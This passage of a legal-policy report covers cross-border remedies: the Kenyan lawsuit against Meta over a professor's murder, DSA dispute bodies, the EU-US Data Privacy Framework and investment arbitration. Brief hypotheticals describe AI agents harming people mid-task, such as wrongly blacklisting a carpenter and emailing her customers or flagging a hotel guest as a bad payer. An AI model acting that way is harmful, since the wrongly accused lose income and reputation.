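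Members of the European Parliament argued in October 2026 over reviving the withdrawn AI liability rules, according to *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026). Alex Agius Saliba, a Maltese Socialist, called the withdrawal "a big mistake". Arba Kokalari, a Swedish centre-right member who led Parliament's work on the AI omnibus, replied that the AI Act already provided a full rulebook. But the Act has no rules on compensation, and the amendments she worked on delayed the requirements whose breach could have helped claimants.

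Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green, wants a liability law that also covers the testing and development of AI, which would go further than either directive. The product liability directive applies only once a developer has put a product on the EU market or into commercial use there, so a European whose files an agent destroyed during a test in California could not rely on it.

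## Ethiopian claimants against Meta in a Kenyan court

The EU's liability rules mainly protect people in Europe. Abrham Meareg, an Ethiopian whose father was murdered during the war in northern Ethiopia, is relying on Kenya's constitution to sue Meta, the American company that owns Facebook. He says Facebook's ranking system, which chooses the posts each user sees, spread calls to kill his father. The system is simpler than an AI agent because it only puts other people's posts in order.

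### The killing and the claim

In October 2021 Facebook users accused Meareg Amare, a chemistry professor at Bahir Dar University, of supporting Tigrayan fighters. *Facebook Posts ‘Led To My Dad’s Murder’* (Goldberg, 2026) reports that the posts gave his department and home address, and that one urged readers to "drink his blood". His son Abrham repeatedly reported them through Facebook's online form. On 3 November, three weeks after the first post, men followed the professor home and shot him dead (Gathimba, 2026, *Meta Returns to Kenya’s High Court Over Hate Speech in Ethiopia*). Abrham says Facebook replied eight days after the murder that the posts had broken its rules.

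The second claimant, Fisseha Tekle, wrote reports for Amnesty International on abuses by all sides in the war and received death threats on Facebook. He lives in Kenya and says he cannot go home. The third is the Katiba Institute, a Kenyan organisation that defends the country's constitution. The three claimants filed their petition at the High Court in Nairobi on 14 December 2022, supported by Foxglove, a British non-profit that campaigns against abuses by technology companies.

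Katiba Institute's *Court gives go-ahead for landmark case to stop Facebook spreading murder* (2025) lists what they want:

- a formal apology for the professor's murder;
- a fund for victims of hate and violence incited on Facebook, provisionally 250 billion Kenyan shillings (about $2 billion) for harm from ordinary posts and 50 billion (about $400 million) for harm from sponsored ones;
- changes to the ranking system, so that it stops promoting viral hate and pushes death threats down, starting with the emergency steps Facebook took after the Capitol riot of January 2021;
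- enough moderators for East and Southern Africa.

The last demand is based on a claim about staffing. Martha Dark, who helps run Foxglove, told Goldberg that at the time of the murder Facebook had about 25 moderators for Ethiopia, who covered three of the country's 86 languages. Meta has said it employs staff with local knowledge and can find posts that break its rules in the most widely spoken Ethiopian languages.

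Article 20 of Kenya's constitution makes its Bill of Rights binding on "all persons", including companies, whereas the American constitution mostly restrains the government. Article 22 lets anyone go to court over a violation, on their own behalf or in the public interest, and forbids a fee for starting the case. The claimants therefore did not need a contract with Meta, Kenyan citizenship or a duty of care of the kind that troubled the lawyers in Singapore. They do have to show that the constitution applies to what Meta did.

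### Meta's objection

In September 2023, Meta asked the High Court to strike out the petition. The ruling on that request, *Meareg & 2 others v Meta Platforms, INC* (Kenya Law, 2025), sets out the company's position, as given by Emma Pagan, one of its senior lawyers.

Pagan said that Meta is registered in Delaware and has no employees or infrastructure in Kenya. The events happened in Ethiopia, and Abrham and Fisseha had opened their accounts there. In her view, the Kenyan constitution does not apply outside Kenya. A contractor in Kenya had moderated posts for Meta until March 2023. She also said the court could not implement the remedies from Kenya because they concern Facebook's algorithm and moderation.

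Meta also argued that the dispute was about a contract. According to Pagan, the terms of service that Facebook's users accept send disputes to a federal court in northern California or a state court in San Mateo County, where Meta has its head office. Kenyan courts normally avoid constitutional questions if they can settle a case on another basis. The claimants answered that they were not alleging a breach of the terms, and that contract law could not give them what they sought.

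The contractor was Sama, which ran a moderation centre in Nairobi for much of sub-Saharan Africa. Its work there ended three months after the petition and six months before Meta's application. The claimants said the centre had been responsible for moderating content in Amharic, the language of many of the posts, and had failed to remove the posts Abrham reported.

### The ruling of April 2025

Justice Lawrence Mugambi dismissed Meta's application on 3 April 2025. He found that the petition concerned acts or omissions by "content moderators based in Kenya" that might affect human rights elsewhere, and that such a case "perfectly falls within the purview" of the High Court. Neither the centre's later closure nor the fact that most of the harm was in Ethiopia changed this. He also held that the contract argument did not remove the court's jurisdiction.

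The judge relied on a narrow link to Kenya, the moderators, although the claimants had also pointed to Facebook's Kenyan users and the advertising Meta sells there. If the Court of Appeal adopts the same reasoning, a company that sells advertising in a country but moderates from elsewhere could still argue that the ruling does not apply to it.

Mugambi's ruling was more cautious than the Katiba Institute's announcement, which said it "confirmed that the case falls within the jurisdiction of the Kenyan courts". He was deciding only whether to end the case early, which Kenyan courts do when a claim is plainly hopeless, and he noted that the two sides disagreed about Meta's presence in Kenya. He then certified the case as important enough for a bench of at least three judges, whom the Chief Justice appoints. The questions he listed for them included the court's jurisdiction over digital decisions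 "made in Kenya with a wider reach", so Meta could contest jurisdiction again at trial.

Kenyan courts had already rejected similar objections from Meta in two lawsuits by people who worked at the moderation centre. Nothias describes both in *Jurisdiction over Meta Inc. in Kenyan Courts*. Daniel Motaung, a South African moderator, sued in May 2022 over working conditions, and 183 moderators sued in March 2023 over their dismissal. In September 2024 the Court of Appeal let both cases proceed. These decisions only partly help Abrham, because the moderators worked in Nairobi and suffered their losses there.

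### The appeal, to December 2026

Meta appealed. Foxglove's *The case Meta has fought tooth and nail to stop* reports a hearing in Nairobi just over 1,300 days after the petition, which puts it in July 2026. Dark said in October that the Court of Appeal could rule "any day now". Meanwhile the claimants asked the High Court to let them add new evidence, and Gathimba reports that the court was due to hear Meta's arguments against this on 12 November. No decision on the appeal or the new evidence had been reported by early December.

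Four years after the claim began, no court has examined whether Facebook's ranking system contributed to the murder. The moderators' cases suggest that winning on jurisdiction may not speed up a case much. allAfrica's *Kenya* (2026) reports that the labour court again postponed its rulings in both cases in February, 17 months after the Court of Appeal let them continue.

Delay also makes it harder to pursue the alternative Meta proposes, which is to sue in California. The state normally allows two years to sue over a death, and for this death that period ended in November 2023, while the parties were still arguing about jurisdiction in Nairobi. If the Court of Appeal sends the claimants to California, they will have to persuade an American court that the time limit was suspended while they pursued the Kenyan case, unless Meta agrees not to invoke it.

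### What a win would still need

At trial the claimants would have to prove causation. The killers were third parties, and the posts might have spread without the ranking system. Abrham told Goldberg that the killers quoted what they had seen on Facebook. That would connect the posts with the murder, but the claimants would still need evidence of how widely the ranking system distributed the posts, and Meta holds those records.

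If the claimants won, they would probably have to enforce the judgment in the United States. Meta says it has nothing in Kenya and formerly had only a contractor there. Kenyan procedure lets a successful claimant collect debts that others owe the loser, so a court might order Kenyan advertisers to pay the claimants what they owe Meta. These debts would fall far short of 300 billion shillings, and many advertisers pay in advance.

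Kenya and the United States have no treaty on enforcing judgments, so California's own law would apply. Its statute on foreign judgments that award money, like the Hague Judgments Convention, bars a retrial and allows refusal for fraud or public policy. A court may also refuse recognition if the parties had agreed to settle the dispute elsewhere, and Meta would certainly cite its terms of service on this point. A court must refuse recognition if the foreign country's courts do not offer impartial justice, or if the court that gave the judgment lacked jurisdiction over the defendant.

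The jurisdiction test could be hard to meet. The statute accepts a foreign court's jurisdiction over a company that had a business office in the country, if the claim arose from business done through that office. Sama's centre was Sama's office, and Meta would say it was never Meta's. The statute also lets judges accept other connections, and hiring people in Nairobi to decide which Ethiopian posts stay online is a fairly strong connection to a claim about those decisions. It accepts jurisdiction over a defendant who appeared voluntarily, but not one who appeared only to object to jurisdiction, so Meta has a reason to be careful about how it defends the merits in Kenya.

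Meta would also have an argument under the SPEECH Act, a 2010 federal law. The act bars American courts from enforcing foreign defamation judgments unless the foreign law protected speech as well as American law does, or the defendant would also have lost in an American court. It defines defamation broadly, to include claims that false statements damaged someone's reputation or caused emotional distress. That definition might cover the part of Fisseha's claim about false accusations, but a claim that posts led to a killing fits it less well.

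The non-financial remedies would be even harder to enforce, because the California statute covers only money judgments. In 2017 the Supreme Court of Canada upheld an order requiring Google to remove a company's websites from its search results worldwide, in a dispute over copied products. At Google's request, a federal court in California blocked enforcement of the order in the United States. An American court would probably also block an order to change Facebook's ranking system, and would almost certainly not compel an apology. Kenya could still punish Meta for disobeying, but only through whatever the company has or wants there. The fund is the only one of the claimants' four requests that an American court might realistically enforce.

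### Suing in the United States

Meta's argument that the case belongs in California is sound as far as jurisdiction goes. In *Daimler v. Bauman* (2014), the US Supreme Court refused to let Argentines sue a German carmaker in California over allegations that its Argentine subsidiary had helped the military dictatorship abduct and kill workers. A state's courts can hear claims about a company's conduct anywhere in the world only if the company is "at home" there, as Meta is in California. A company is normally at home in the state where it is incorporated and the state where it has its head office. An American court may also dismiss a case that another country's courts could hear more conveniently, and it gives less weight to a foreigner's choice of court than to an American's. But Meta could hardly call California inconvenient after choosing it in its own terms.

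The problem is finding a claim that American law would accept. The Alien Tort Statute of 1789 lets foreigners sue in federal courts over serious violations of international law. In *Kiobel* (2013), Nigerians living in the United States sued Shell over abuses in Nigeria, and the Supreme Court held that the statute does not normally cover conduct abroad. In *Nestlé v. Doe* (2021), six Malians who said they had been enslaved on cocoa farms in Ivory Coast argued that the company had made its main decisions in the United States. The court held that general corporate decisions there are not enough to support a claim. The claimants against Meta could reply that engineers in California built the system that spread the posts, which is more specific than a general decision, but no court has accepted that argument in a case like theirs.

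Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996 is a bigger obstacle. It prevents courts from treating a platform as the publisher of what its users post. In *Force v. Facebook* (2019), victims of Hamas attacks and their relatives argued that Facebook's algorithms had brought Hamas members together. A federal appeals court in New York held that Section 230 protected the company even when its software recommended the content. In 2024 an appeals court in Philadelphia ruled the opposite way in a case against TikTok, treating the recommendations as the platform's own speech. Neither ruling binds California's federal courts. Kenyan courts do not apply Section 230, which is a great advantage for the claimants.

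### Briskin v. Shopify

*Briskin v. Shopify* (2025) concerns the reverse situation, in which someone in the United States sues a foreign company. Brandon Briskin, a Californian, bought clothing on his phone from a Californian shop, and Shopify, a Canadian company, processed the payment. He alleges that Shopify also put tracking software on his phone without his consent, used the data to build a profile of him, and sold the profile to merchants.

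Because Shopify was not at home in California, Briskin had to meet a three-part test. The company must have deliberately directed its conduct at the state, the claim must arise from or relate to that conduct, and hearing the case there must be reasonable. Shopify argued that it had not aimed at California because it treats customers the same everywhere. It won two lower rulings on this argument, but in April 2025 the federal appeals court for the western states reversed them by ten votes to one. The court held that Shopify had aimed its conduct at California by knowingly installing software on a device it knew was there, even though it does the same everywhere else. The dissenting judge objected that companies could now be sued wherever a customer's phone travelled. The court decided only where Briskin can sue, not whether Shopify did anything wrong.

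Both *Briskin* and the Kenyan ruling depend on what the company did that connects the claim to the place. Mugambi found the connection in people working in Nairobi, while the American judges found it in software acting on a phone and did not require local staff. *Briskin* does not help a foreigner who was harmed abroad by a foreign company. In *Asahi* (1987), the U.S. Supreme Court thought it unreasonable for California to hear what remained of a dispute between a Taiwanese and a Japanese manufacturer. The carpenter in Uruguay could sue the American developer in its home state, but an American court would turn away her claim against the debt-collection firm in Singapore.

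### The local link when an AI agent does the harm

Companies that run AI agents from abroad also use local people, for instance to check the agents' work or answer complaints. If the debt-collection firm paid a contractor in Montevideo to review disputed listings, and the contractor left the carpenter's name on the list, the carpenter could make the argument that succeeded before Mugambi. It would not matter that she had no contract with the firm, or that the firm itself had no employees in Uruguay.

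Her claim would also avoid two of Abrham's difficulties. Section 230 protects platforms from liability for what other people write, but the agent itself wrote the email to her customers, so the firm and the developer would have a weaker defence. The causal chain is shorter too, because the email went straight to her customers, although they still chose to cancel.

But a local workforce is an unreliable basis for jurisdiction. A company can avoid future claims by moving the work, and governments that want the jobs may not welcome the lawsuits. Gathimba writes that Kenya's government, eager for outsourcing work, has in effect sided with Meta. An agent may also need no local reviewers. The approach in *Briskin* suits such agents better, but it depends on the company knowing where the affected person's device was. If an agent infers from an email signature that a customer is in California, and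 nobody at the company reads it, a court would have to decide whether the company knew.

The Kenyan case also depends on support that few people harmed by an agent will have. Foxglove, the Katiba Institute and a Kenyan legal team support Abrham, and seven organisations, including Amnesty International, joined the proceedings as interested parties. They have kept going for four years because the case is about a murder and could affect millions of Facebook users. Two cancelled orders in Uruguay would not attract such help unless the same agent had mistakenly listed many other people.

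## Appeal bodies that already take complaints from abroad

Abrham Meareg reported the posts about his father through Facebook's own form, and when that failed, he could only go to court. Someone in the EU whose report a platform rejects can now ask an independent body to review the decision, without a lawyer and usually free of charge. Europeans can also complain about American companies that hold their personal data, under the EU-US Data Privacy Framework. Neither scheme is specific to AI agents. The first mostly covers decisions about posts and accounts made by a platform's staff or by its moderation software, which is simpler than an agent. The second covers personal data however a company uses it.

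### Certified dispute bodies under the Digital Services Act

Article 21 of the Digital Services Act (DSA) lets users take a dispute with a platform to any certified out-of-court dispute settlement body, whether the dispute is over a removed post, a suspended account or a rejected report. The Czech Telecommunication Office's *Out-of-court dispute settlement body* explains that people who reported illegal content can do this too, and that nobody has to try the platform's own complaints system first. A woman who finds a false accusation about herself on a platform she has never used can therefore report it and contest a decision to leave it up. Platforms run by small or micro enterprises do not have to cooperate with the bodies.

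A national regulator certifies each body for up to five years. The body must have relevant expertise, be independent of platforms and users, and pay its reviewers the same whatever they decide. Once certified in one country, it can take disputes from the whole EU. In 2024 the Irish media regulator, Coimisiún na Meán, certified Appeals Centre Europe, a company registered in Ireland, for disputes over how platforms apply their terms and conditions (Coimisiún na Meán, 2024).

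The platform pays the body's fee even if the platform wins, and the fee cannot exceed the body's costs. Users pay nothing or a nominal amount. Users who lose do not have to cover the platform's costs unless they acted in obvious bad faith, and users who win can recover their reasonable expenses from the platform.

This arrangement gives the bodies a reason to favour users, because users choose the body and every case brings in a fee. Appeals Centre Europe also has a tie to Meta, since its start-up money came from the trust that Meta endowed for its Oversight Board, but its results don't suggest that it favours Meta. In disputes over removed posts and posts left up, it disagreed with Facebook and Instagram in about 61% of the cases it reviewed, and with TikTok equally often.

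### How Appeals Centre Europe decides a dispute

Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report* (2026) sets out the procedure. Users fill in a form in one of seven languages and name the decision they dispute. Staff check whether they can take the dispute, and they exclude those about impersonation, hacked accounts, copyright and illegal content. The falsely accused woman could argue that the post broke the platform's rules, for example on harassment, but she would need a different body or a court to rule that it was unlawful.

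Staff then ask the platform for the post or, if it suspended an account, for the last post that led to the suspension. Reviewers decide whether the platform applied its own rules correctly, taking human rights into account. A decision takes 65 days on average.

If the content does not arrive within 30 days, the centre may issue a default decision in the user's favour. When a user wants a post taken down, reviewers can often still judge it by opening the link, but they cannot do this for a post the platform has already removed.

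Under Article 21, the bodies' decisions do not bind the platform, though platforms must engage with the bodies in good faith and users can still go to court. Binding decisions would probably have needed a full right of appeal to the courts, because a private company would be settling disputes about free speech. Such appeals would bring back the cost and delay the scheme is meant to avoid.

### Results from April 2025 to March 2026

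Appeals Centre Europe received more than 24,000 disputes in these 12 months, about 12,400 of them eligible. According to its earlier report, it received nearly 10,000 disputes between November 2024 and August 2025, about a third of them within its scope (Appeals Centre Europe, 2025).

By the end of March 2026 the centre had made 10,285 decisions. Reviewers saw the content in only 2,907 of these cases, and they overturned the platform's decision in 1,714 (59%) and upheld it in 1,193. The other 7,378 were default decisions, or 72% of the total. The results differed greatly by type of dispute:

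| | Account suspended | Post removed | Post left up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eligible disputes | More than 5,000 | About 2,000 | Nearly 5,000 |
| Decisions after seeing the content | Fewer than 150 | Nearly 600 | More than 2,100 |
| Share of these that went against the platform | 35% | 52% | 63% |
| Default decisions | About 5,000 | About 1,200 | About 1,100 |

The scheme works worst for account suspensions, which most resemble the Uber drivers' cases because a suspended user may lose her income. Platforms sometimes say they cannot find the content, or send only the text of the user's profile. The user then wins by default but usually learns nothing about why the platform suspended her. A platform loses little by ignoring a dispute body, since it faces nothing like the default judgment that made Uber reactivate drivers' accounts.

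These are the results of one body. Others handle different platforms or decide whether content is illegal, and their results may look quite different.

### What an overturn rate can show

The overturn rate depends on who complains, so a rate of 59% does not mean that platforms get 59% of their decisions wrong. Suppose a platform removes a million posts, 1% of them by mistake. If 59 of the 10,000 wronged users complain, along with 41 of the 990,000 others, reviewers will overturn 59% of the disputed decisions. The rate would be the same if the platform had removed 20% of the posts by mistake and the same 100 complaints had come in. People who are sure of their case probably complain more often.

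Organisations that bring many disputes also affect the figures. Three groups that campaign against hate speech, from Slovakia, Poland and Belgium, brought more than 1,000 of the roughly 2,150 disputes over posts left up in which reviewers saw the content, and they won 68% of their cases. Without those cases, the overturn rate for posts left up would fall from 63% to about 58%. Some groups use disputes to build evidence of wider failings, which is legitimate but means they do not pick posts at random.

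Platforms also influence the rate by choosing which content to send. They supplied the content in about a third of disputes over removed posts. If they tend to send it in cases they expect to win, the true rate among all the disputes is higher than 52%, but they may equally send whatever is easiest to find.

The rate is still useful to someone deciding whether to complain, because they would be joining the same self-selected group. The rate also depends on the type of complaint. Reviewers sided with the user in 70% of disputes over posts left up after a hate speech report, but in only 31% of those over posts left up after a misinformation report. The platforms had already made these decisions, some after an internal appeal, so the more than 1,700 that were overturned show that the platforms' own checks miss real mistakes.

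### Whether platforms comply

Appeals Centre Europe cannot give an overall compliance rate because platforms do not consistently tell it how they have responded to its decisions. In the campaign groups' cases, it knows of only a handful of decisions that platforms carried out. In the rest, they rejected the decision or did not reply.

Platforms have not always acted on the centre's decisions. A photographer in Czechia complained in December 2025 that Facebook had removed an artistic nude, even though it was blurred as Meta's rules require. The centre found for the photographer, and Meta restored the picture in March 2026. That month a media charity complained about a TikTok video in which someone had used AI to make a newsreader appear to announce Russian missile launches. The centre found that it broke TikTok's rules, but the video was still online in mid-April.

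Regulators have some power to change this. Article 35 of the DSA lists carrying out such decisions among the ways a very large platform can reduce the risks it must manage, so repeated refusal could count against a platform in an investigation. Fines under the DSA can reach 6% of worldwide turnover. Platforms, regulators and dispute bodies are also working on recommendations for better practice, including on account suspensions. For now, if a platform ignores a decision in a user's favour, the user has to go to court, where the decision may help persuade the judge but is not binding.

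### The Data Privacy Framework and its complaint ladder

The GDPR restricts sending personal data to countries that protect it less well than the EU does. In July 2023 the European Commission decided that American companies could receive Europeans' data if they joined the Data Privacy Framework. To take part, a company certifies to the US Department of Commerce every year that it follows a set of data-protection principles. Joining is voluntary, but the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against a company that breaks its public promise to follow the principles. More than 3,700 companies had joined by November 2026, according to *EU, US officials unmoved by litigation potentially impacting Data Privacy Framework* (Duball, 2026).

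In return for the data, the companies accept complaints from people in the EU, and most also cover people in Britain and Switzerland under parallel arrangements. A complaint moves up a ladder:

1. The person complains to the company, which has 45 days to reply.
2. She takes the complaint to the independent body the company has chosen, free of charge. Companies can choose a private dispute service or a panel of EU data regulators, and must choose the panel for data about their own employees. The panel gives binding advice within 60 days.
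3. Her national data regulator refers the complaint to the Department of Commerce, which has 90 days to try to resolve it.
4. The FTC can investigate the company, though it acts for the public and does not have to take up her case.
5. If the problem remains, she can demand binding arbitration. This requires her to have tried the first three steps, but not the FTC.

The complaint process costs little and requires no foreign lawsuit until the last step. Even then, the company cannot object that it never agreed to the arbitrators' jurisdiction. The European Consumer Centres, by contrast, can only try to arrange a settlement.

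### What the arbitrators can order

The arbitrators can order a company to give the person access to her data, or to correct, delete or return it, but they cannot award money. *Information for EU/EEA and UK (or Gibraltar) Individuals / How to File*, from ICDR-AAA, the American organisation that runs the arbitrations, says that filing is free but claimants must pay their own lawyers. The person's data regulator can help her prepare the claim. Arbitration is not available if a court has already given a final judgment on the same claim, or if an EU regulator has the power to resolve it directly with the company.

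An award is made under American arbitration law, so the person can ask an American court to enforce it where the company is. This avoids the main obstacle facing the Kenyan claimants, whose request for changes to Facebook would fall outside California's law on foreign judgments. Someone who also wants compensation can still sue for it if any law gives her a claim.

A complainant may have a better chance of getting money before she reaches arbitration. VeraSafe (2026), a private service that 254 companies use as their independent body, allows compensation under its procedure. She could therefore win money from a free dispute service, but if she then had to take another complaint to arbitration, the arbitrators would have no power to award any.

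### How few people have used the ladder

The European Commission's *Report from the Commission to the European Parliament and the Council* (2024) reviewed the Framework's first year. Companies told the Commission that they had received very few complaints, if any. The panel of EU regulators and the Department of Commerce had received none. The FTC had received a few that mentioned the Framework, but the five that the Commission describes concerned companies outside it or data that had not come from the EU. Nobody had asked for arbitration by the time of the review in July 2024.

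Newer figures exist for the private dispute services. BBB National Programs, an American non-profit, serves about 700 companies:

| Year to mid-July | Complaints from the EU, UK and Switzerland | Eligible or potentially eligible |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 87 (EU only) | 2 |
| 2025 | 115 | 2 |
| 2026 | 49 | 1 |

The 2024 figures come from the Commission's review, the 2025 figures from BBB National Programs' *Data Privacy Framework Services Procedure Report 2024-2025* (2025), and the 2026 figures from Sridhar, Osei-Tutu and Sullivan's *Data Privacy Framework Services Procedure Report 2025-2026* (2026). The service closed both 2024 cases because the complainants stopped replying. VeraSafe had six eligible complaints in the first year and resolved two, both about accessing or deleting data. In the year to July 2026 it received 39 complaints and found none eligible.

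VeraSafe says the low number meets its expectations, particularly for clients whose privacy practices it has checked. That may explain part of it, but the more important reason seems to be the one the Commission suspected, that people did not know their rights or how to use them. A user notices when a platform deletes her post, and the platform has to tell her why and how to appeal. She will rarely notice that a company in Ohio has kept her address too long, and may never have heard of the company. Appeals Centre Europe received more disputes in an average day than these two services together received from everyone in five months, mostly because its users knew something had happened to them.

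### Automated decisions under the Framework

The Framework covers personal data that a company uses in automated decisions, but its principles include no equivalent of Article 22 of the GDPR. When the Commission approved the Framework, it reasoned that any automated decision would usually be made by the European company that collected the data, under the GDPR. It also pointed to American laws on lending, jobs, housing and insurance. The EDPB had advised that specific rules on automated decisions were needed.

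Suppose a Belgian hotel chain sends its guest records to an American company, whose AI agent mistakes one guest for another and marks her as a bad payer. Other hotels that use the company's service then refuse her bookings. She can use the ladder to have the record corrected, and arbitrators can order the correction if the company refuses. They cannot order a review of the refused bookings or make anyone pay for her spoilt holiday. But a correction would stop the harm from continuing, so she has more recourse than the carpenter in Uruguay.

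For anything further, the guest would have to rely on the GDPR. She could complain to the Belgian regulator about the hotel chain, which chose to share her data. If the GDPR also applied directly to the American company, she could invoke Article 22 against it.

### Philippe Latombe's challenge

The Court of Justice struck down the Framework's two predecessors, Safe Harbor in 2015 and Privacy Shield in 2020. Both times, it found that American surveillance practices fell short of EU standards on privacy and redress, according to WilmerHale's *European Court of Justice to Review Challenge to EU-U.S. Data Privacy Framework* (2025). Philippe Latombe, a French member of parliament, wants the court to strike down the Framework too. He sits on the board of CNIL, the French data regulator, but sued in a personal capacity, according to Allioui's *The General Court of the European Union upholds the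 Data Privacy Framework* (2025).

Latombe's case is mainly about American intelligence agencies, which the complaint process does not cover. Europeans complain about those agencies through a separate process that ends at the Data Protection Review Court, which the US government created in 2022. He argued that this court is not independent and that the agencies collect data in bulk without prior authorisation. He also objected that the Framework has no rule like Article 22.

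The EU's General Court dismissed all of Latombe's claims on 3 September 2025. It found that the review court's independence had enough safeguards and that review after data collection can be sufficient. Latombe appealed on 31 October 2025, asking the Court of Justice to set aside the judgment and annul the Commission's decision. Duball reports that he was still waiting for a ruling on 19 November 2026.

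A newer problem concerns the FTC, which enforces the companies' promises. In *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026), the US Supreme Court upheld the president's removal of an FTC commissioner without cause. The European Commission's 2023 decision had relied on the FTC's independence, and in July the EDPB asked the European Commission to review the Framework. noyb's *US Supreme Court just blew up EU-US Data Transfers* (2026) takes the strongest view of the ruling's effect. Alex Greenstein, who runs the Framework at the US Department of Commerce, replied that the FTC can still enforce companies' commitments. The European Commission is still assessing the matter.

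The ruling may matter little to Latombe's appeal, because EU courts judge a decision by the facts at the time the Commission adopted it. It would matter more in a case planned by Max Schrems, whose lawsuits ended both earlier agreements. He was preparing the case in August 2026 but had not filed it by 19 November.

If the Court of Justice annuls the decision, companies will lose this legal basis for receiving new data, but not necessarily their duties over data they already hold. After the court struck down Privacy Shield in 2020, its members still had to keep their promises, and VeraSafe still accepts complaints under both earlier agreements. The complaint steps could therefore remain available for old data, but new companies would have no reason to join.

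### What AI agents would need

The DSA requires platforms to take part, whereas American companies join the Framework because they want European data. A legal duty brings in companies that would prefer to stay out, but it works only as far as the regulator can enforce it against them. It reaches the large platforms because they have offices and revenue in the EU, though they often ignore the appeal bodies' decisions. Such a duty would probably have done little against Clearview AI. Because the Framework offers market access in return, its drafters could ask for more, including binding arbitration in the company's own country, but it leaves out every company that does not need the data. A member can also withdraw, although it must then delete or return the data, or keep protecting it.

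Some decisions by AI agents already fall under these schemes. If a platform used an agent to suspend accounts, suspended users could go to a dispute body, because Article 21 does not distinguish between kinds of software. If someone's agent posted a false accusation on Facebook, the person accused could dispute Meta's refusal to remove the post, though the body would review Meta's decision and not the agent's. An American company that has joined the Framework must answer complaints about data its agents use.

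These schemes rely on conditions that are missing for most other agents. No general law obliges a deployer to submit to outside review, and no public register lists deployers and their dispute bodies the way the Department of Commerce's list does for companies. A platform has to give users the reasons for a decision and say whether it used automated means, but most agents do not even tell people that they are AI. A reviewer would also need the agent's log. Platforms store posts as part of their business and still failed to hand them over in most disputes, so a deployer with a poor log, or none, is unlikely to do better.

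Another difficulty is that the DSA exempts small firms, because a dispute fee or a compliance team costs them proportionately more. But a firm with ten employees can run an agent that contacts thousands of people. If lawmakers copied the exemption for agents, the debt-collection firm in Singapore might be exempt just because it is small.

Deployers depend on companies that could demand something in return, such as card networks and app stores. American Express already offers to cover mistaken purchases by agents registered with it, but only for its cardholders. The carpenter could use neither of the existing schemes, because she lives outside Europe and the Singapore firm cannot join a framework for American companies. If she lived in Porto and the agent had posted its warning on Facebook, she might get an independent decision on the post in about two months, but the dispute body could not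 review the emails to her customers.

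## Investment arbitration and the Chevron case in Ecuador

A company that joins the Data Privacy Framework agrees in advance to arbitrate with Europeans it doesn't know. In more than 2,000 treaties, governments have made a similar promise to foreign investors. Investor-state arbitration lets an investor bring a claim directly against a state before a panel of arbitrators. The carpenter in Uruguay could not use it, because it only covers investors' claims against states. But a company that develops AI agents might use it to challenge a ban, a fine or a compensation order meant to protect people like her.

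A dispute over oil pollution in Ecuador shows what each side can do across borders, though it did not involve AI. Villagers in the Amazon won a judgment for billions of dollars against Chevron, an American oil company, but have collected nothing. An American court found that their lawyers had obtained the judgment by fraud. Chevron used a treaty to claim its legal costs from Ecuador, and arbitrators awarded it about $215 million.

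### From the treaty to the tribunal

Most investment arbitration claims rest on a bilateral investment treaty, in which two states promise to protect each other's investors and to arbitrate disputes with them. An investor needs no contract with the state, because it accepts the treaty's offer of arbitration by starting a case. The United States and Ecuador signed their treaty in August 1993.

The claimant must be an investor from the other country. A company usually has the nationality of the country where it is registered, so a multinational can often gain a treaty's protection by holding its business through a subsidiary there. The cigarette company Philip Morris used Swiss companies to sue Uruguay over its tobacco rules. Investors generally cannot sue their own state, and according to the Swedish law firm Vinge, the ICSID Convention, one of the main treaties on these cases, rules this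 out. An "investment" can be a factory, shares, contracts or intellectual property.

The treaty also limits which wrongs an investor can claim for, so a regulator that misapplies its own law has not necessarily breached it. The treaty normally bans discrimination against foreign companies and expropriation without compensation. Expropriation includes measures that make a business worthless without formally taking it. The treaty also promises "fair and equitable treatment", a vague standard that covers arbitrary conduct and denial of justice (a serious failure by the state's courts).

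Each side normally appoints one arbitrator, and the two sides or an outside authority choose a third to preside. Chevron appointed Horacio Grigera Naón and Ecuador appointed Vaughan Lowe. Albert Jan van den Berg took over as president in 2020. Critics say arbitrators have reason to please investors, because only investors can start the cases that give arbitrators work. Defenders reply that the state appoints as many arbitrators as the investor does.

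### Enforcing an award

The ICSID Convention of 1965 created the International Centre for Settlement of Investment Disputes, a World Bank body in Washington. More than 150 states belong to it. Their courts must treat an ICSID award of money as a final judgment of their own and cannot refuse to enforce it, even on grounds of public policy. The losing side can ask a new three-member committee to annul the award, but only for reasons such as an arbitrator's corruption or a serious breach of procedure.

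Awards made outside ICSID, including Chevron's, depend on the New York Convention of 1958 for enforcement abroad. A court may refuse to enforce one if, for example, the arbitrators exceeded their powers, a court in the country where the arbitration had its legal seat annulled the award, or enforcement would violate public policy. These grounds resemble those in the Hague Judgments Convention, but the New York Convention has far more members, about 170, including the United States, China and Singapore.

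State immunity protects a state less against an investor with an arbitration award than against most other claimants, because the US Foreign Sovereign Immunities Act has an exception for such awards. Law360's *Split DC Circ. Backs Venezuela's $108M Arbitration Order* reports that a divided appeals court in Washington upheld an award of more than $100 million to a Barbadian oil investor. Collecting the money is harder, because creditors can usually seize only property that the state uses for commercial purposes, not its embassies.

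### The villagers' judgment

In 1964 Ecuador granted oil rights in its Amazon region to TexPet, a subsidiary of the American company Texaco, and to a subsidiary of Gulf. TexPet ran the oil fields until 1990, when Ecuador's state oil company took over. Residents say TexPet poured toxic wastewater into streams and left open pits of oil waste. Chevron, which merged with Texaco in 2001, says TexPet cleaned up its share of the sites under a settlement with the government, and blames the state company for the rest. King & Spalding, which represented Chevron, dates the settlement to 1995. The residents reply that the government could not settle claims that belonged to them.

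The arbitrators accepted that TexPet's drilling had polluted the area, but the scale is disputed and some published figures are wrong. IISD's *Chevron to collect over USD 200 million in decade-old arbitration*, an analysis from a research institute critical of investment arbitration, repeats an allegation that Texaco spilled 80 times as much oil as BP's Deepwater Horizon disaster. Deepwater Horizon released about 206 million gallons, and 80 times that would be about 16 billion. IISD separately puts the wastewater at 18 billion gallons, which suggests the comparison counts wastewater as oil.

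Residents first sued Texaco in New York in 1993. Texaco argued that the case belonged in Ecuador, much as Meta argues that Abrham Meareg's case belongs in California. The American courts agreed, on condition that Texaco accept the jurisdiction of Ecuador's courts. In 2003, 48 residents sued Chevron in the oil town of Lago Agrio. On 14 February 2011 Judge Nicolás Zambrano ordered the company to pay about $18.2 billion:

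- $8.65 billion, mainly for cleaning up the pollution and for health care;
- $0.86 billion for the organisation representing the residents;
- $8.65 billion in punitive damages, which Chevron could have avoided by apologising in time.

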